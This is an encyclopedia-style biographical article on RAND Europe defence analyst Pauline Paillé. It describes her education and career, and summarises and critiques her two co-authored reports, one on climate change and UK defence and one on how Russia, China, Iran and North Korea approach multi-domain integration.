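# Pauline Paillé, defence and security analyst at RAND Europe

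## Education, earlier posts and work at RAND Europe

Pauline Paillé is a defence and security analyst who has worked at RAND Europe, a not-for-profit organisation that researches public policy for governments and other clients. Her subjects include terrorism, hybrid warfare, climate change and new military technology. She has a master's degree in international politics from Sciences Po Bordeaux and worked for think tanks and two French ministries before joining RAND. The main source for her career is a two-paragraph profile, *Pauline Paillé*, on the website of the University of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP).

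### RAND Europe and its defence clients

RAND Europe is the European arm of RAND, a research organisation based in Santa Monica, California. It has offices in Cambridge, Brussels and The Hague, and works on health, education and employment as well as defence. Its methods include large-scale data analysis, scenario planning and gaming, in which participants play out a situation to see how decisions might turn out.

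RAND Europe's defence, security and justice research group is the part of the organisation closest to Paillé's field. Its topics include military strategy, equipment buying, personnel policy, technology trends and the resilience of societies, according to RAND Europe's *Defence, Security and Justice*. Most of its clients are public bodies. *A Changing Climate* (Cox, Knack and colleagues, 2020) lists clients including national ministries of defence, UK government departments, the European Commission and non-governmental organisations. CSaP's profile of one of the group's deputy directors, *Erik Silfversten*, adds NATO and the European Defence Agency, the EU body that helps member states develop military capabilities together.

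Clients usually bring the question they want answered, so an analyst's publications at an organisation like RAND Europe reflect what clients needed as well as what the analyst prefers to study. In March 2024, for example, the Defence AI & Autonomy Unit of the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) and the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office jointly commissioned a short study of military AI. According to RAND Europe's *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, most earlier research had looked at the tactical level or at non-military topics, and the two departments wanted a first look at the strategic risks and opportunities.

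The MOD sends some of its questions to RAND Europe through the Global Strategic Partnership (GSP), a consortium of research, academic and industry organisations that RAND Europe leads. RAND Europe formed it to supply research to the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre (DCDC), the MOD's think tank at Shrivenham in southern England. A 2018 MOD news story, *Research partnership visits Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre (DCDC)*, calls the members DCDC's "new research partners" and names two of them, the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) and the University of Exeter. The consortium could also call on outside specialists, including the defence technology company QinetiQ and the military historian Sir Hew Strachan.

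The GSP's legal basis is a strategic analysis contract between the Secretary of State for Defence and RAND Europe, according to UK Strategic Command's *Strategic Analysis support contract to DCDC*. DCDC can ask for studies, and RAND Europe can bring in other members when a subject calls for them. During 2023 and 2024 the GSP wrote four papers for DCDC on the future of command and control, the arrangements through which commanders direct military forces. The second, on how the MOD might organise command and control as a whole, drew on "significant input from across the GSP", according to RAND Europe's *Command and Control in the Future*. DCDC has since become a new organisation, Defence Futures, and the consortium continues to serve the MOD. The Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank, lists itself as a member on its *Partners* page.

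Paillé's link to the GSP goes back to at least 2020, when the consortium's study of climate change and UK defence came out. The study is the earliest known RAND Europe report with her name on it.

### Education and earlier posts

Paillé took her M.A. in international politics at Sciences Po Bordeaux. She also attended the University of California, Berkeley, and Laval University in Quebec City as part of what CSaP calls her multidisciplinary studies. The CSaP profile lists no degree, subjects or dates for either university.

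Before joining RAND, Paillé researched international security for several organisations, including the IISS, a London-based institute that studies military power and conflict, and the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington, D.C. She was also an analyst at the French ministries of Defence and Foreign Affairs, which gave her experience of government, the kind of client RAND Europe mostly serves.

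The profile gives no dates or order for these posts. It also omits her duties at the ministries and whether her think-tank work consisted of staff jobs, fellowships or shorter projects. The IISS was among the first members of the GSP, but the profile does not connect her time there with the consortium.

### Research areas and current post

CSaP lists the following areas of work for her at RAND Europe:

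- counterterrorism and efforts against violent radicalisation
- violent extremism
- hybrid warfare
- security in Europe and internationally
- emerging and disruptive technologies and their effects
- climate change

A good share of the list is about terrorism and extremism. Radicalisation is the process through which a person comes to support or use violence for a cause, and one of RAND Europe's two main strands of research on it examines why it happens. For a study of the internet's role, researchers interviewed extremists, convicted terrorists and senior police investigators, and drew on 15 cases. They concluded that the internet makes radicalisation easier but is not its only driver. In another study, researchers used Twitter data to examine online radicalisation in six African countries.

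The other strand is research on whether prevention programmes work, which is hard to establish. Governments rarely evaluate these programmes and often design them on untested assumptions, according to RAND Europe's *Focus on Preventing and Countering Violent Extremism*. There is also no agreed way to measure a change in someone's behaviour. RAND Europe's researchers reviewed 48 evaluations from 2013 to 2017 and recommended better evaluation designs, including experiments or quasi-experiments where appropriate. They also built an online framework that matches types of extremist behaviour with tools for measuring them. The overview credits this work to teams without naming their members, so it describes the field Paillé worked in but doesn't show what she contributed.

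The remaining areas relate more closely to military planning. Hybrid warfare combines military with non-military means, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, and often stops short of open war. Emerging and disruptive technologies are new technologies, such as AI and autonomous systems, that governments expect to change how armed forces work and fight. Climate change matters to defence analysts because heat and flooding can damage bases and equipment, and disasters increase demand for military help.

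Her job title in the profile is "Analyst, RAND Europe". This appears to be a specific grade, since RAND Europe's *Research Staff* also has research assistants, junior analysts, senior analysts and research leaders. The profile is undated. It was still online with the same title in June 2026, but such a page can stay up long after a person has changed jobs, so it shows that Paillé worked at RAND Europe as an analyst but not that she still does.

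## Published reports and co-authors

Paillé is named as a co-author of two RAND Europe reports. *A Changing Climate* (Cox and colleagues, 2020) covers the effects of climate change on UK defence. *Multi-Domain Integration in Defence* (Black, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) covers how Russia, China, Iran and North Korea think about combining operations on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. The GSP carried out both studies for the MOD. Neither title page shows who did which part of the work, so each report's findings belong to its authors jointly.

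### Climate change and UK defence

The MOD commissioned the climate study in November 2019, while it was developing a climate change strategy. It wanted to know how climate change would affect its activities up to 2035, and how it should assess and respond to those effects. DCDC had already described the general trend in its 2018 survey of the future, *Global Strategic Trends*. The US, French and New Zealand defence departments had also published reports on the subject.

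Cox and colleagues chose 2035 because it was far enough ahead to be useful to planners but near enough to limit guesswork. They decided not to focus on academic research that disputes climate change or its link to conflict. When they write that food shortages and poor governance could together lead to riots and violence, they are relying on an earlier DCDC assessment and have not weighed the evidence against it. They also avoided ranking climate change above other threats or recommending particular equipment and investments.

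The team reviewed 27 sources, interviewed experts and held four workshops. Only two of the sources were peer-reviewed papers, and the rest were mostly policy and industry reports. The interviewees came from governments, NATO, the European Defence Agency and universities, and the team found most of them through its own contacts. The team reported 12 interviews, but its annex lists 11. Three of the workshops were internal. The fourth, at Shrivenham in January 2020, included participants from the MOD, other departments, industry and academia.

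The report's method is a sensible way to find out quickly what might go wrong, but it is much weaker on how likely or serious each problem would be. Most of the findings are about things that "could" or "may" happen, and the report says that looking ahead to 2035 involves some speculation.

#### Main findings

The authors sorted their findings by the Defence Lines of Development, the MOD's standard list of the components of a military capability, such as training, equipment, personnel, infrastructure and logistics.

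One likely effect is more demand for military help after disasters, in the UK and overseas. About half the world's people live in coastal regions, and a flood in a major foreign city could require troops, helicopters, clean water and medical care. Several disasters at once would leave service personnel with less time to recover between deployments. They may also need different skills. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–2020, for example, some air force personnel had not been trained to use aerial water bombers.

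Some of the experts expected the armed forces to need more people to meet this demand. Others thought a civilian force, or an international emergency force organised through NATO or another body, could do the work instead.

Climate change could also make it harder for the forces to train and operate. High temperatures in Afghanistan reduced the loads helicopters could lift. In California, rising seas could cut the beach area available for military training by 50 to 77 per cent. In 2018, Hurricane Florence delayed a US Marine unit's certification for deployment. Much of the most specific evidence on training is American, and the authors argue by analogy that the UK could face similar problems.

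Military bases are at risk from floods, fires and storms, especially on the coast. They also depend on civilian power grids, railways and water systems, so a base could survive a flood and still be unable to work normally. Damage to suppliers' factories or transport links could delay equipment deliveries.

Most of the experts thought training, personnel and organisation were less pressing than the other areas, which included equipment, infrastructure and logistics. This ranking is a useful guide to expert opinion, but a small group produced it, and the workshop participants spent less time on logistics and organisation than on the other subjects.

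#### The framework, with the Arctic as an example

The study's central product is a six-step procedure for turning general knowledge about climate change into MOD policy:

1. Establish what the MOD and other departments already know.
2. Map the government's existing climate policies.
3. Identify challenges and opportunities for defence.
4. Decide which of them to tackle first.
5. Draw up policy actions.
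6. Monitor and evaluate the results, and repeat the cycle as conditions change.

Cox and colleagues made the first two steps cover climate change in general to reduce the risk that the MOD would miss an important issue because nobody had treated it as a security problem before.

The authors use the Arctic as an example in the first step, and other parts of their report make it possible to follow the example through the rest. In step 1, officials sort a problem by how well they know its possible outcomes and how well they know the likelihood of each. The combination determines which method they should use:

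| | Outcomes clear | Outcomes uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Likelihoods well known** | Risk: use risk assessment or cost–benefit analysis | Ambiguity: use scenarios and consultation |
| **Likelihoods poorly known** | Uncertainty: test how far the results depend on the assumptions | Ignorance: scan for new developments and keep plans flexible |

The Arctic fits best under ambiguity, because scientists know a lot about how warming will open the region to shipping, but it is unclear how governments will respond. Paillé and her co-authors therefore suggest using scenarios and consultation.

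In step 2, officials would collect existing UK policies and commitments that affect the Arctic. In step 3, they would work out what the changes mean for defence. Possibilities in the report include a need for ships that can cope with very cold water, new transport routes for military equipment and crisis operations in the far north.

In step 4, a workshop would score each issue from −2 to +2 on three criteria: how soon the problem will arise, how soon the MOD must act, and the consequences of doing nothing. For example, a workshop might give the need for cold-water ships +1 for the urgency of the problem but +2 for the urgency of action, because ships take years to design and build.

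That long lead time also matters in step 5, which uses a decision tree to pick out actions the MOD needs to start early. One possible action is to require cold-water performance in the business case for new ships. In step 6, a senior official would track progress, using measures that allow for the years before a new ship enters service.

The scoring system needs some repair before anyone uses it. On the third criterion, a "very low" cost of inaction scores −2 and no cost scores 0, so an issue the MOD could ignore at no cost would rank above one with a very low cost. The system also has no rule for combining the three scores, although the result could depend heavily on which criterion counts most.

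The procedure is also slow. The authors' estimates for the six steps add up to 15–20 months if the MOD takes them one at a time, and that includes only the preparations for step 6. They say later rounds might be quicker.

#### Recommendations

Cox and colleagues made six recommendations to the MOD:

- Adopt a tool for developing climate policy, such as the six-step framework.
- Coordinate with other departments, the emergency services, civil society and industry.
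- Show leadership by writing a clear climate strategy for defence and building climate change into military planning.
- Review whether bases and other property can withstand extreme weather, and repeat the review every five to ten years or so.
- Test how equipment would perform in a changed climate, and consider requiring climate-resilient designs in new purchases.
- Use research and new technology to anticipate threats, including simulations for training when real sites are unusable.

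The review of bases is the most concrete of these recommendations, since it has a clear object and a suggested timetable. The others leave more for the MOD to work out. The authors say that the MOD can carry out the recommendations in any order, and that how far it goes depends on its ambition and resources. They don't estimate what any of the recommendations would cost, so it is hard to judge which would be the best use of a limited budget.

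### Multi-domain integration

The second report is about a change in how the UK planned to organise military operations. UK doctrine recognises five domains in which armed forces operate: land, maritime, air, space, and cyber and electromagnetic, the last of which includes computer networks and radio signals. Multi-domain integration means coordinating activity across these domains, and with the rest of government and allies, to achieve more than the parts could separately.

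Multi-domain integration overlaps with the older idea of "joint" operations, in which two or more services work together. But services and domains do not match exactly. The Royal Air Force has ground troops who defend airfields, so a single service can operate in two domains. The Army and the Royal Marines can run a joint operation entirely on land. Black and colleagues add that "joint" usually refers to the middle, operational level of war, while multi-domain integration also covers national strategy and small-unit tactics.

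Much of the thinking came from the United States. In the later Cold War, the US Army and Air Force developed AirLand Battle, a plan for using ground and air forces together against a larger Soviet-led army. American planners returned to the problem in the 2010s, when they worried that rivals could use missiles and other weapons to keep US forces out of a region. The UK has a smaller force and different priorities, so the authors argue it should not simply copy the American approach.

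#### Question and method

DCDC commissioned the study in May 2020, while it was writing the UK's own concept. It wanted to know whether Russia, China, Iran and North Korea were developing similar ideas, and if so, how. The team had three weeks, in which it reviewed public sources and earlier RAND research, interviewed five RAND experts and wrote a case study of each country. The University of Exeter and a consultancy, Newman & Spurr, supported the work.

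The report presents its findings as a basis for further investigation, not as definitive. Reasons for caution include the short timetable and the choice of interviewees, all five of whom worked for the organisation leading the study. The evidence is also uneven, as the annexes contain detailed case studies of Russia and China but not of Iran and North Korea, because too little public information exists about those two countries' evolving military ideas.

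#### Findings

According to RAND's *How do Russia, China, Iran and North Korea approach multi-domain integration*, a summary of the study, none of the four countries has an exact equivalent of the UK concept. All of them put great weight on having better information than an opponent, especially before a conflict or in its early stages. Their ideas developed largely in reaction to threats they perceived.

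Russian strategists see non-military measures as part of war, while Western governments tend to see them as ways to avoid it. One Russian method, reflexive control, is to feed an opponent information that leads it to act in Russia's favour. Another, disorganisation, aims to disrupt an opponent's command system so that the opponent cannot coordinate its forces. Russia also relies heavily on its army. A mission that would involve several services in the UK might therefore need only one in Russia, which makes direct comparison of the two countries difficult.

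The findings on Russia may be out of date, because the team did its research in 2020 and RAND published the report in January 2022, a month before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The examples from Ukraine therefore come from the earlier phase of the war.

Chinese planners think of a future war as a contest between whole military systems. They aim to attack the links that hold an advanced force together, such as its communications, rather than concentrate on destroying individual ships, aircraft or units. China also hopes to gain the advantage without open fighting, by using every kind of state power. Black and colleagues found that China's purchases, training and reforms fit these ideas, but that its forces could not yet fully carry them out. Chinese sources disagreed about when the forces would be ready, with estimates ranging from the 2020s to 2050.

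Iran's approach is more defensive. Iran wants to deter or resist an American invasion, and it has few developed ideas for large conventional attacks on other countries. It compensates with unconventional methods, including cyberattacks, covert operations and allied armed groups elsewhere in the Middle East.

These differences lead to the study's most useful lesson, that the UK should understand each country's approach on its own terms instead of forcing it into Western categories. For example, an analyst who looked only for a Russian version of the UK concept could miss reflexive control, because it doesn't depend on coordinating military services. RAND also concludes that having a doctrine is different from being able to carry it out, and that each side could misread the other's plans.

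AI is a minor topic in the report. Black and colleagues list it among the technologies that make it easier to connect forces across domains. They also mention China's emerging idea of "intelligentised warfare", which would use AI, data analysis and cloud computing to support operations by people and computers together. No known report by Paillé is mainly about AI, autonomy or human–machine teaming.

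#### What happened to the UK concept

The study's results helped DCDC define multi-domain integration in the summer of 2020 and provided background for the first chapter of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Multi-Domain Integration* (2020), which set out the concept that November. The public version of the study followed more than a year later.

The UK Ministry of Defence has since archived that paper because the UK has adopted NATO's concept of multi-domain operations. The government now also uses NATO's term, according to its web page *Driving Integration*. The change may be smaller than it looks, since Black and colleagues had already noted that NATO's working definition in 2021 combined elements of the American and British approaches.

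### Co-authors

Paillé has 11 co-authors across the two reports. Paillé wrote the climate study with Kate Cox, Anna Knack, Martin Robson, Neil Adger, Jon Freeman, James Black and Ruth Harris, and the multi-domain study with Black, Alice Lynch, Kristian Gustafson, David Blagden and Fiona Quimbre.

Black is the only co-author on both reports. Two reports are too few to call him a frequent co-author, particularly as the first had eight authors. He was a research leader in defence, security and infrastructure at RAND Europe when the second report came out, and the contact for questions about it. He has since written about AI without Paillé. His chapter *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (Black, 2026) is about what military AI means for strategy, beyond the more common debates about autonomous weapons and targeting.

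Harris also worked on both studies. She co-wrote the climate report while director of RAND Europe's defence, security and infrastructure research group, and was one of two quality reviewers for the multi-domain report. Blagden's field overlaps with the subject of the multi-domain report, which cites a 2020 work of his on deterrence and coercion across domains, where a state threatens an opponent in one domain to influence its behaviour in another.
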